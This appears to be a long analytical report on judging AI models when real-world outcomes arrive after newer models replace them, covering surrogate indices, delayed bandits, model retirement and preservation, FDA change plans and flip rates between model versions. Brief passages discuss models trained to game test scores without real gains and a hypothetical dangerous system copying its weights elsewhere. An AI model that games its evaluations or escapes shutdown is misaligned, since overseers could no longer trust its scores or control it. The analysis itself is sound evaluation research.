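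The method makes three assumptions. The new experiment must compare similar groups, which random assignment ensures. The early measurements must together satisfy Prentice's condition. The third assumption, comparability, is that people with the same early measurements and starting characteristics have the same expected outcome in the old and the new data. Athey and colleagues note that earlier work on surrogates relied on comparability without stating it. Comparability matters most for AI, because the old data come from retired models and from years when patients and users may have differed.

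The old data don't have to record which treatment each person received, so in principle researchers could use even records that say only "ChatGPT," the kind Zhang's letter on mental health studies criticized. The version is still worth recording, because without it researchers could not check whether the relation between signal and outcome had differed between versions.

### A nine-year test

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a California programme that helped people on welfare find work. The research organization MDRC ran a randomized trial of GAIN in the late 1980s. In Riverside, 4,405 people took part and 1,040 formed the control group. Over the next nine years, GAIN raised the average employment rate there by 6.4 percentage points. Without using that result, Athey and colleagues tried to estimate it from the first few quarters of data. They used data on 13,725 people at three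 other sites to learn how early results predict later ones.

The table compares their estimates with those from a simpler method, which assumes that the average effect so far will last for the full nine years. All effects are in percentage points.

| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
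| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 36 | 6.4 | 5.8 |

After six quarters, the index was close to the true effect, while the simpler estimate was almost twice as high because the programme's benefits later faded. An AI developer that releases a model every six months would release 3 newer models during an 18-month wait for results, instead of 18 during a nine-year wait.

However, nobody could have known that six quarters were enough without seeing the nine-year results. After one quarter, the index had a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.5 to 1.7, which was narrow but far too low. Such an interval reflects chance variation but not the possibility that the index's assumptions are false. Athey and colleagues suggest building a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies, so that people evaluating a new programme would know which signals to use and how long to wait.

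The test also supports comparability less than the close match suggests. Among people with the same early results and characteristics, average employment in Riverside differed from that at the other sites by about 1.1 percentage points, which is small but too large to attribute to chance. Without assuming comparability, six quarters of data could only place the effect between a loss of 7.6 points and a gain of 19.4. The four sites were in the same state and ran the programme at about the same time, so the test provides little evidence on whether a relation lasts from one decade to the next.

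*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested the index over a shorter delay, using experiments in which Netflix randomly assigned customers to different versions of its service. Predictions from the first 14 days led to the same statistical conclusion as the results after 63 days about 95 percent of the time. But the predictions identified only 79 percent of the versions worth launching by one measure, and 65 percent by another, so much of the agreement was probably about versions that made no clear difference.

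### Learning when rewards are late and keep changing

Computer scientists study a closely related problem called the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A learning algorithm repeatedly chooses one of several options and observes only the reward from that option. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option.

Vernade, György and Mann (2020), in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, studied learning when rewards arrive late and the options change. If the options change completely in the time a reward takes to arrive, every reward is out of date when the algorithm receives it, and learning is impossible. Judging AI by outcomes would fail for the same reason if each release were unrelated to the last and replaced it before any results came in.

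An early signal can solve this problem. Vernade and colleagues give the example of a website that recommends books. A book's popularity rises and falls, so the share of users who download it keeps changing. But they assume that someone who has downloaded a book is always equally likely to read it. The website can then estimate the download rate from the past few days and the reading rate from years of records. In general, the value of an option is a sum over the possible signals:

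value of an option = sum of (current chance of the signal × average reward after that signal)

In the simulations, three signals led to average rewards of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. An option that produced these signals with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 therefore had an expected reward of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.70. If the probabilities changed to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, its expected reward would fall to 0.42. The algorithm could detect this fall from new signals, without waiting for new rewards.

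The options can change completely, but the average reward after each signal must stay the same. The reward must also depend only on the signal, whichever option produced it, which is Prentice's condition again. An algorithm that uses signals incurs regret from the delay roughly once for each kind of signal, rather than having to wait out the delay after every change. With 14 changes and three kinds of signal, that means about 3 delays' worth of regret instead of 15.

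Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, proved that whether early signals help depends on how stable the relation between signal and reward is. If that relation can change in any way at any time, early signals don't help at all in the worst case. If it is stable, they help however erratically the options change, as long as there are fewer kinds of signal than rounds of delay. So a developer can replace its models as often as it likes and old outcomes will still be useful, if the same signals keep leading to the same results.

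An early signal can lead to the wrong choice even when only some rewards are unrelated to it. Vernade and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which 30 percent of rewards were unrelated to the signal. The option with the better signals was then worth 0.52 and the other 0.56, and their algorithm failed to learn which was better. When only 10 percent of rewards were unrelated to the signal, the option with the better signals was still the best, and the algorithm did well.

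### How a successor can break the relation

The relation between an early signal and a late outcome can hold for every retired model and still fail for the next one if that model improves the signal in a new way. Athey and colleagues give an example in which the old data come from informative online advertisements, where people who click are often interested in the product and go on to buy it. Clickbait gets more clicks without making anyone more interested, so a prediction of purchases based on clicks will be too high.

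Training a model on the signal makes this more likely. Say that a program's score on a set of tests is the sum of its real quality and its author's knack for passing tests, and that only quality affects how long the software keeps running. If quality has a variance of 4 among old models' programs, and the knack, which is unrelated to quality, has a variance of 1, each extra point on the tests predicts this much extra quality:

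4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8 points

Suppose the developer then trains a new model on the tests, and the new model's programs score 5 points higher. The old relation between test scores and quality predicts a 4-point gain in quality. If the model has only become better at passing tests, the real gain is zero.

Choosing the model with the highest score would not cause this error by itself. If the candidates came from the same population as the old models, the factor of 0.8 would already account for the likelihood that the top scorer is unusually good at tests. But training changes the population because it rewards anything that raises the score. A more capable model may also find ways to raise the score that earlier models could not.

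*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 specialists, including staff from 15 online platforms, who met to discuss this kind of problem. One described "metric gaming." Users who are active after 7 days also tend to be active after 60, so a team might send everyone a notification every 7 days. That would raise the early figure without giving people a lasting reason to return.

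In another case that Sigerson and colleagues cite, Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and other low-quality content for a random group of users. After a month, those users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. The specialists thought such reversals were rare and mostly involved content quality, pricing or aggressive attempts to make money. But their experience comes from ordinary product changes, and reversals could be more common among models trained to maximize the early signal.

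A successor can also distort the measurement. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) considers an AI judge that grades answers from an old and a new version of a product. The new version's share of good answers is 2 percentage points higher, but the judge is 3 points less likely to recognize a good answer when it comes from the new version. As a result, the new version appears to be 0.25 points worse. Grading more answers makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error.

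An index built on earlier successful drugs would also undervalue a new drug that extended patients' lives without the early improvement in lung capacity seen with those earlier drugs.

### Several signals and repeated checks

Several early signals can be more reliable than one, because it is harder to improve all of them without improving the outcome. Clickbait attracts clicks, but visitors leave quickly, so measuring time on the website as well as clicks reduces the error. Using several signals works less well if the developer trains on all of them at once, so there is reason to keep some out of training. Combined signals can also be hard to interpret. The specialists in Sigerson and colleagues distrusted complicated indices because nobody could explain why they had changed, and they found it hard to do better than an early measurement of the outcome itself.

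The other reply is to keep checking the relation and correct it when it changes. Landesberg and Narayan did this for AI judges. They used a small sample of answers with trusted grades to convert the judge's scores into predicted grades, then tested whether the predictions were right on average for each new configuration. They ranked 99 percent of pairs of configurations correctly using trusted grades for only 5 percent of the questions. The conversion also worked for three other configurations but failed for one instructed to be unhelpful, and the test detected the failure.

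This is encouraging, but GPT-5 supplied those grades immediately. When outcomes are slow, nobody has trusted grades for a new model at release, so this check can only show whether the relation held for earlier models. Outcomes that arrive between the early signals and the final result can give some warning that the relation is failing, and Athey and colleagues suggest testing an index on them. A company that uses lung capacity at 12 weeks to predict survival could first check how well that measurement predicts lung capacity at 52 weeks, although a relation that holds for a year can still fail later.

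### How many past releases it takes

Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, asks when a team can release a change to an AI product because it scored better on a test, without first trying it on users. The team needs to know whether past changes that raised the score also improved outcomes for users. Prentice's condition isn't enough to establish this, even if it holds within every past release. The relation between score and outcome might still differ between releases, and then the team couldn't infer anything about the next release's effect on users from a higher score.

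In Schultzberg's worked example, a company changes its customer-support agent, and a test explains 60 percent of the variation in how much past changes helped customers. A new version has to score about 2.9 percentage points higher on the test before the risk that it makes things worse falls to 10 percent. This rule would approve 14 percent of changes and reject 6 percent, and the company would still have to try the other 80 percent on customers.

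The sample size in this analysis is the number of past changes, not the number of customers. Schultzberg simulated a rule designed to keep harmful changes below 5 percent of those released. The rule missed that target 20 percent of the time when it was based on 100 past changes, and 6 percent of the time when it was based on 400. A developer would need many years to release 100 models. It could collect smaller changes much faster, such as new instructions for the same model, but Schultzberg's method requires past changes to be of the same kind as the next one. A new model may affect users in ways that new instructions did not.

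Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 real headline experiments from the website Upworthy. An AI judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and changes in that rating explained only about 2 percent of the variation in how headline changes affected clicks. The weak relation isn't surprising, because the judge rated clarity rather than appeal. The rule correctly approved nothing and sent every headline to an experiment.

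AI can also supply the early signal by simulating users. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) points out that a long-term prediction then depends on both how simulated behaviour relates to real behaviour and how early behaviour relates to the late outcome.

Relying on a signal also makes it harder to notice when it stops working. A team that releases changes based on test scores alone no longer runs the experiments that would reveal a weakening relation between scores and outcomes. Schultzberg therefore recommends running a full experiment on a random sample of approved changes. If the outcome takes years, the results will come too late for the model in the experiment, but they can still show whether the signal is safe to use for later models.

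## The case for keeping models fixed or redesigning the trial

People who hold the fifth view want to change how developers release models and how researchers test them, to reduce reliance on old data. The earlier views assume that developers will replace a model before its outcomes arrive, but developers choose when to release and retire models, hospitals choose when to upgrade, and researchers choose which model to test and what to do when a better one comes out. A hospital that kept one model for five years would have five years of outcomes for the model it was using. Aircraft makers already work this way, since they freeze flight-control software once regulators have certified it and need approval to change it.

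### How old the models in medical research are

The most direct evidence on these choices comes from medicine. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) analysed 11,628 records of papers on language models in healthcare, published between January 2023 and June 2026. For the 5,775 that named a model whose release could be dated, it measured the time from the release of the newest model named to the paper's publication. The average lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the spring of 2026.

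Some of the rise is automatic. Once a developer stops updating a family of models, that family gets one quarter older every quarter. If researchers had kept studying the same mix of families as in 2023, the average lag would have reached 10.92 quarters. The trend would have been 0.753 quarters per quarter, compared with 0.329 in reality, so the move to newer models offset

1 − 0.329 ÷ 0.753 ≈ 56 percent

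of the ageing.

There were only 84 randomized trials, the strongest kind of evidence, and they tested the oldest models of any original research. Of these trials, 58 named a model in the title or abstract. The median trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for preprints (papers posted before peer review). The table compares four kinds of paper. It counts a model family as discontinued if its last release came before 2024, and the last column excludes discontinued families.

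| Type of paper | Share on discontinued families | Share that specified the version | Extra lag among current families, in quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized trials | 62 percent | 50 percent | 0.02 |
| Reviews | 65 percent | 37 percent | 0.09 |
| Comparisons of models | 25 percent | 83 percent | −0.28 |
| Preprints | 16 percent | 77 percent | −0.09 |

Surprisingly, the last column shows that among papers on current model families, trials lagged no further behind than other research. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that trials are out of date mainly because researchers choose to test older models, not because trials take a long time. If they are right, researchers could solve much of the problem simply by testing newer models.

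### Old choices or slow trials?

The data don't support that conclusion, because a family can be current when a trial begins and discontinued by the time it ends. Suppose a team designed a trial of GPT-3.5 in March 2023, when its latest release was weeks old, and published the results two years later. Bin Tareaf and colleagues would count this as a trial of a discontinued family with a lag of eight quarters, even though the team had picked a new model. They say that trials take one to two years, or four to eight quarters, from design to publication. The median lag for trials was seven quarters, so the time needed to run and publish a trial could account for all of it.

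Their method also obscures how long trials of current families took. When a paper names a family, they assume it used the newest version available on the day of publication. They meant this assumption to be generous to researchers, and it is for the overall trend. But it makes a trial of GPT-4 appear to switch to a newer model each time OpenAI releases one. With the release dates they use, a paper that names only GPT-4 can't have a measured lag of more than four quarters, even if the trial ran for three years. They illustrate their method with a trial from spring 2026 that names GPT-4. If it used the original version, the true lag was 13 quarters.

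Such cases make up half of the comparison, since only 22 trials named a current family and 11 of them named GPT-4. Another four named DeepSeek. Its first release in the paper's table dates from spring 2024, so only fairly quick trials could have finished in time to be counted. Bin Tareaf and colleagues acknowledge that 22 trials can't rule out an effect of trial length, but they still attribute the difference between trials and other research to the choice of model. That claim is too strong, because their method would hide most of any effect of length.

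A third problem is that the search treats the bare word "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5, which makes the models used in trials look older than they are. A trial published in early 2026 that used GPT-4o, but had only "ChatGPT" in its abstract, would get a lag of 12 quarters instead of 3. Trials were unusually likely to leave out the version, so this mistake probably affects them more than other research.

Researchers' choices may still explain part of the lag. A quarter of the trials tested models at least two and a half years old, which is longer than the usual one to two years. To find out how much of the lag is due to choice, someone could check whether a newer model than the exact version tested was available on each trial's registration date. Until then, the audit is good evidence that trial results concern old models, but not that researchers could easily have avoided the lag.

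### Keeping old models available

If trials are slow, researchers can try to keep using the same model until the trial ends. One method is pinning, which means requesting an exact version, such as the GPT-4o snapshot of August 6, 2024, instead of whatever the developer currently offers under that name. Wolfrath and colleagues compare this with reporting a drug's lot number. Pinning would address Zhang's complaint that "GPT-4" was not one system.

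Pinning works only while the developer keeps the version running. Wolfrath and colleagues counted 8,931 mentions of models in 5,242 papers and found that 42 percent were of models that had been retired or soon would be. Only 2.9 percent were of models already retired when the paper appeared, although the share was a third for Claude Sonnet 3.5. The median time between publication and retirement was 538 days, so other researchers usually have some time to rerun a published study. That is long enough to repeat an experiment on stored cases, but not to follow new patients for several years.

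Even GPT-4, which lasted unusually long, was available for only 43 months. A trial that followed each patient for three years would have had to enroll every patient within seven months of GPT-4's release to finish before the shutdown. Wolfrath and colleagues add that a developer may change a hosted model without announcing it, by updating its weights, redirecting requests to another model or altering hidden instructions.

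Open-weight models avoid both problems, because anyone can keep a copy of the weights and run it indefinitely. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend them for work that must be reproducible years later, and suggest storing the weights alongside the paper. Researchers would also need to save the instructions and settings they used. But open-weight models made up only 12 percent of the mentions, while closed commercial models, which often perform better, made up 78 percent. A hospital that insists on open weights may therefore have to accept a weaker model to get better evidence.

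Developers of closed models could preserve them too. In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers future models that it uses significantly inside the company, but it doesn't give outsiders the right to use any of the preserved models. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models publicly available rises roughly in proportion to their number.

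Anthropic has made one exception, for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still use the model through Anthropic's website, and developers can request API access. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because users and researchers liked it, and has not promised the same for other models. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised the original promise for going further than any he had seen from other developers, but thought Anthropic still had much to do on practical access.

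Outcome research would need only limited access to a retired model. A developer could load the model a few times a year, run it on cases that researchers submit, and return the outputs. This would be enough to find the concordant cases in an old trial, and it would presumably cost far less than serving the model to the public continuously.

Preserving every model may also be unsafe. *On model weight preservation* describes a hypothetical AI system so dangerous that its developer has to shut it down quickly. Keeping the weights might then be reckless, because someone could steal them or the system could copy itself elsewhere. This is a good reason to allow exceptions to a promise like Anthropic's, but it hardly applies to a model that helps radiologists read scans.

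Hospitals benefit fully from a fixed model only if they keep using it. If the patients' results arrive after every hospital has stopped using GPT-4, a research team that kept it running will have a better record of the model, but that won't make the results relevant to those hospitals.

### Trials in which the model can change

Another option is to design the trial so that the model is a replaceable component, as Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest. For example, researchers could randomly assign clinics to work with or without an AI assistant, and let the clinics that have one upgrade it under rules set in advance. The trial would measure the effect of offering an assistant that the clinics keep up to date. That may be more useful to know, because a hospital that buys an assistant will probably upgrade it too.

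The British RECOVERY trial added and dropped COVID-19 treatments as it went along, and compared patients on each treatment with patients who received usual care over the same period. A trial of AI models could also keep a comparison group throughout, so that improvements in usual care aren't mistaken for improvements in the model.

The weakness of this design is that it measures an average. Suppose a trial has 2,000 patients with the assistant and 2,000 without, about 70 percent of whom do well. The developer releases four versions during the trial, and each advises 500 patients. The first three raise the share who do well by 6 percentage points, but the fourth lowers it by 2. The average effect is then

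(6 + 6 + 6 − 2) ÷ 4 = 4 points

with a 95 percent margin of error of about 2.8 points. The trial shows a clear benefit, while the version in use at the end is doing harm. Looking at the fourth version alone would not settle the matter, because with only 500 patients in each group the margin of error is about 5.7 points.

Researchers can reduce this problem by not upgrading everyone at once. If half the clinics keep the old version for a few months after each release, researchers can compare successive versions directly and, after several releases, estimate how much they vary. The value of a developer's record depends on that variation. Even a trial that allows the model to be replaced therefore needs the developer to keep the old version available for those months.

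The trial doesn't remove the delay either. If patients' outcomes take three years, the first results will be about the first version, and applying them to the current version assumes that it resembles the earlier ones. But the trial does sample several versions, chosen by a known rule, instead of just one.

The design also suits some uses better than others. A clinic's assistant gives new advice every day, so a better model can take over halfway through the trial. Rentosertib is a finished molecule, so a newer model can't improve the pills that patients in the trial are already taking. For drug design, a test that stays relevant as models change would evaluate a company's whole process for developing drugs, and each drug would count as roughly one case.

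Buyers can often insist on such arrangements. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school that nearly signed a licence forbidding any "test or review" of an AI product. The vendor removed the restrictions after last-minute negotiations. US federal agencies have a stronger position, since under government rules they should not sign contracts that would prevent them from testing high-stakes AI tools. Ho and colleagues recommend pilots, randomized trials and continued monitoring after purchase. A contract could also require the vendor to keep an old version running until a trial ends, but a single clinic may lack the bargaining power to get this.

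Trials can be worth this trouble even when users already like a product. Ho and colleagues describe a randomized trial of an AI tool for staff who handle unemployment claims in Colorado. The staff gave the tool good reviews, but the trial did not show that it saved them time.

### Approving changes in advance

Regulators face the same choice between freezing a product and letting it improve. The FDA's answer for medical devices that use AI is the predetermined change control plan. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer that applies to sell a device can include a plan with three parts:

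- The changes it intends to make later.
- How it will develop, test and introduce each change.
- An assessment of what the changes could do to the device's benefits and risks.

If FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The first plans appeared in 2020, before Congress explicitly authorized them. In 2026, an international forum of regulators finalized a document on how other countries could adopt them.

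These plans suit a company that knows roughly what it will change, such as one that expects to retrain a heart-scan model every year on more scans. The changes have to be specific and keep the device within its intended use. It would be much harder to write a plan for replacing a device's language model with one that another company has not yet built. The manufacturer could commit to tests that any replacement must pass, but it could not say much about how the replacement would differ.

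FDA raised this problem in August 2026 in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that invites comments and doesn't set policy. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency asks how device makers could detect and respond to updates from their model suppliers, for instance through contracts or technical controls. It also suggests that suppliers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models with FDA, and device makers could then cite those filings.

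The paper also asks whether FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the manufacturer monitors it closely afterwards. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) argues strongly for this. It points out that a study before launch measures a version the manufacturer froze months earlier, while monitoring covers the version patients encounter. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies bring such devices to market, so it has an interest in lighter requirements, but its point is fair.

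How much monitoring can replace depends on how quickly harm appears. The discussion paper's options include repeating the original tests, having clinicians review samples of the device's output, and watching for changes in its performance. All of these give early signals and would probably catch a model that starts recommending the wrong dose. But a model that misses slow-growing cancers could pass every check for years, unless the clinicians reviewing its output could see what it had missed. More than 500 people and organizations have sent comments, and FDA has not yet said what it will do.

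### The cost of waiting

Keeping a model fixed has a cost, because its successor is usually better. Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients a month with the help of a model. A new version will probably help 5 more of them do well, but there is a probability p that it has a hidden fault, in which case 20 fewer will do well. The expected gain from switching is

5 × (1 − p) − 20 × p = 5 − 25p patients a month

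which is positive when p is below 0.2. In general, switching pays if the chance of a fault is less than gain ÷ (gain + loss). If a fault would do 100 times as much harm as the improvement does good, the limit falls to about 1 percent.

If p is 0.1, for example, the hospital should expect to gain 2.5 patients a month by switching. It can estimate p by counting how many of the developer's past releases had serious faults. So even people who want to keep models fixed need the record of past releases, at least to decide how long to keep them fixed.

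The limit of 0.2 assumes that nobody ever finds the fault. If the hospital plans to use the new version for 24 months but would notice a fault earlier and return to the old one, it can accept more risk.

| Time until the hospital notices the fault | Switching pays if the chance of a fault is below |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67 percent |
| 6 months | 50 percent |
| 12 months | 33 percent |
| 24 months | 20 percent |

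This supports upgrading quickly where faults show up soon, and more cautiously where they don't. It also gives hospitals a reason to want old models preserved, since they can't go back to a model its developer has shut down.

Alternatively, the hospital could wait for a trial to show whether the new version has a fault, and switch only if it doesn't. Suppose again that p is 0.1 and the new version would be useful for 24 months. Switching at once and never noticing a fault gives an expected gain of 2.5 × 24 = 60 patients. Waiting 6 months for the trial leaves 18 months of use and a 90 percent chance of gaining 5 patients a month, for an expected gain of 0.9 × 5 × 18 = 81 patients. Waiting 12 months gives only 54, and the two options are equal at a wait of just under 11 months. If the trial takes 24 months or more, waiting gains nothing, because the new version is no longer useful by the time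 the hospital has the result.

Waiting is even less attractive if ordinary use would reveal the fault as quickly as a trial. If the hospital switches at once and notices any fault after 6 months, its expected gain is 0.9 × 5 × 24 − 0.1 × 20 × 6 = 96 patients, compared with 81 if it waits 6 months. A trial is therefore worth waiting for mainly when it can find harm that doctors wouldn't notice on their own. They wouldn't notice a small increase in a common illness, for example, because each case looks ordinary and the excess is visible only against a comparison group.

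### Whether AI can shorten the delay

If AI could speed up testing, people would have less need to slow down releases. But AI may speed up the early stages of research much more than testing, as happened with rentosertib, and untested hypotheses can then pile up.

A growing backlog can lengthen the outcome delay even if each test takes no longer than before. For example, a laboratory with no backlog might be able to test 10 hypotheses a month. If AI raises the number of new hypotheses from 10 a month to 15, the backlog grows by 5 a month. After a year, 60 hypotheses are in the queue, and a new one has to wait six months. If a new model is released every two months, the model that proposed the hypothesis will be three releases behind by then.

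The laboratory doesn't have to test its hypotheses in order. If AI is good at picking the most promising ones, the best ideas might be tested sooner than they used to be, and never testing the weak ones may not matter. Medical research on AI already includes too little testing. Of the 1,390 papers that Bin Tareaf and colleagues found on using language models to support scientific research, seven were trials or other studies designed to show how such tools perform in practice.

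In drug trials, AI could save the most time outside the treatment period. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial should take 39 months from the start of enrolment to the first results, but each patient takes part for only 12. The other 27 months go mainly on finding patients, starting them at different times and analysing the data. AI can't eliminate those months, but even if it did, the results would still take a year, long enough for six model releases at the recent pace.

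Adding patients or users can shorten the wait when each outcome is known immediately, as Waymo's growth did for its claim about deaths. For a disease that takes five years to develop, enrolling ten times as many patients would make the five-year result more precise, but the result would still take five years.

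## How much successive models differ

All five views depend on whether a new model resembles the old one in the ways that affect results. Developers usually compare the two by their average scores, which don't show whether the models succeed and fail on the same cases.

### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image-recognition software, measured the negative flip rate as a share of all cases. Bansal and colleagues had shown a year earlier that negative flips can make a person and an AI system do worse together, even when the update makes the system more accurate overall. The person learns when to trust the system, and an update can add mistakes where they have stopped checking.

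Suppose accuracy rises from 80 to 85 percent. As *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) points out, the negative flip rate can't exceed the new model's error rate, which here is 15 percent. It reaches that limit if all the new model's mistakes fall on cases the old model got right. It is zero if the new model keeps every old success. If the two models' errors are independent, the rate is

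0.80 × 0.15 = 12 percent

The positive flip rate is always 5 points higher, because the difference between the two is the gain in accuracy.

| Negative flips (share of all cases) | Positive flips (share of all cases) | Chance the new model is right where the old one was right | Chance the new model is right where the old one was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 5 percent | 100 percent | 25 percent |
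| 3 percent | 8 percent | 96 percent | 40 percent |
| 12 percent (independent errors) | 17 percent | 85 percent | 85 percent |
| 15 percent | 20 percent | 81 percent | 100 percent |

In the first two rows, the old model's result on a case is a good predictor of the new model's result on the same case. In the third row, it has no predictive value, and in the fourth, the new model is less likely to be right on cases the old model got right than on cases it got wrong. Yet the new model's accuracy is 85 percent in every row. Predicting an average success rate from a developer's record therefore requires only that averages be stable from model to model, however many cases flip, but carrying over the outcomes of individual cases requires flips to be rare.

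### Flip rates in recent language models

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, measured flips in several families of language models. Each model graded passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search query, and a grade counted as correct if it matched a human's. The instructions stayed the same from one version to the next.

Yu and colleagues describe their flip rates as shares of the old model's correct grades, but their accuracy figures show that the rates must be shares of all grades. Accuracy fell by about 21 points between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini. If GPT-5 Mini had missed only 28 percent of the grades GPT-4o Mini got right, accuracy could have fallen by at most 16 points. The table uses the corrected reading. Its accuracy figures are averages over two test sets, and its last two columns are calculated from those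 averages.

| Upgrade | Accuracy before and after | Negative flips | Negative flips if errors were independent | Share of old correct grades lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 48 to 49 percent | 2.3 percent | 25 percent | 5 percent |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 53 to 58 percent | 5.7 percent | 22 percent | 11 percent |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 23 to 38 percent | 6.7 percent | 14 percent | 29 percent |
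| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 59 to 46 percent | 22.6 percent | 32 percent | 38 percent |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 58 to 37 percent | 28.0 percent | 36 percent | 48 percent |

Every upgrade produced fewer flips than independent errors would, so all these successors resembled their predecessors somewhat, but the degree of resemblance varied widely. Gemini 3.8 Flash was almost identical to 3.7, while GPT-5 Mini got wrong nearly half of the grades that GPT-4o Mini got right. Each of these upgrades still counts as one release in the generation gap.

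How much a model's answers change after an upgrade also depends on the instructions. Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second set of instructions, under which the model first rated how well the passage answered a list of questions. The upgrade to GPT-5 Mini then produced flips in only 11.5 percent of cases, and accuracy rose instead of falling. But for most other upgrades, the second set of instructions produced more flips than the first. A hospital checking whether a new model is similar enough to the old one therefore has to test both with the instructions it uses.

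A new model can differ a lot from the old one even when its accuracy is only slightly higher. *MUSCLE* (2024) found that upgrades with smaller gains had more negative flips, cases where the old model was right and the new one is wrong. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. Qwen 3 was 2.8 percentage points more accurate overall. It was reliably better on 15.3 percent of the questions and reliably worse on 12.7 percent, and most of these changes were large. It did better in economics, physics and psychology but worse in law.

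A language model can give different answers to the same question, so asking each question ten times helps separate real changes from chance. Cacioli compared this method with the usual single run for an upgrade of Llama and found that about a quarter of the changes flagged by the single run were noise. The single run also missed 42 percent of the reliable changes. Flip rates from single runs, including those in the table, are therefore approximate. Yu and colleagues repeated their Gemini tests three times and found that average accuracy hardly varied, although individual grades could still have changed.

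Software is closer to the uses where outcomes arrive late. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five upgrades of small open-weight models on the HumanEval programming problems. Each old model had solved between 43 and 125 of the problems counted, and its replacement failed on 10 to 17 of those, which is at least 8 percent and perhaps as much as 40 percent.

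Sheng and Lu tested whether the successes a new model loses are the ones the old model had been least confident about. The old model's confidence was a useful guide for multiple-choice questions. Given one success that was lost and one that was kept, the old model had been less confident about the lost one 65 to 84 percent of the time, depending on the upgrade and the test. On HumanEval the figure was between 44 and 64 percent, not much better than chance. Researchers therefore can't make an old software record safe to reuse just by dropping the answers the old model was unsure about.

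Most of this evidence comes from small models and from tests with short, checkable answers. Larger models may lose fewer of their old successes because they make fewer errors. A new model that is right 99 percent of the time can't have a negative flip rate above 1 percent. But if the concern is rare and serious failures, they may all fall within that 1 percent.

A model can change even when its name stays the same. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which tested models on applying rules with exceptions, found that the cases they failed changed from one month to the next, although no developer had announced a new version. Six weeks later, the same instructions failed to reproduce several of its earlier results. This finding helps the paper's case for a rule-based alternative to language models, but it is also consistent with Wolfrath and colleagues' warning about silent updates.

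### Errors that models share

Flips show how two models differ. Researchers have also measured how much their errors overlap, and the overlap is large even between developers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong. On one public leaderboard of 71 models, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

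More recent models show the same pattern. In *FinGREAT* (2026), 44 models classified 483 passages of financial text. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each made 35 errors, 27 of which they shared. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared only two or three (35 × 35 ÷ 483 ≈ 2.5). A user who replaced one model with the other would see negative flips in 8 of the 483 passages, or 1.7 percent, a lower rate than in any upgrade Yu and colleagues tested. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it shows that models from rival companies can be very alike.

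Sharing a developer seems to add less than one might expect. In Kim and colleagues' data, it raised agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Accuracy mattered at least as much on the first, where a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others about 5 points more often. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve, using 130 models and comparing only those from different developers.

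Later studies disagree about whether models from the same developer tend to fail in the same ways. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which simulated financial markets, found that sharing a developer did not predict shared failures. Two strong models from different companies were more alike than two weak ones from the same company. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) compared 276 pairs of models after adjusting for their ability and the difficulty of each question. The two pairs with the most similar remaining errors were a pair of Phi models and a pair of Llama models. Models from the same family therefore seem to share some specific weaknesses, but much of the similarity between leading models is unrelated to who built them.

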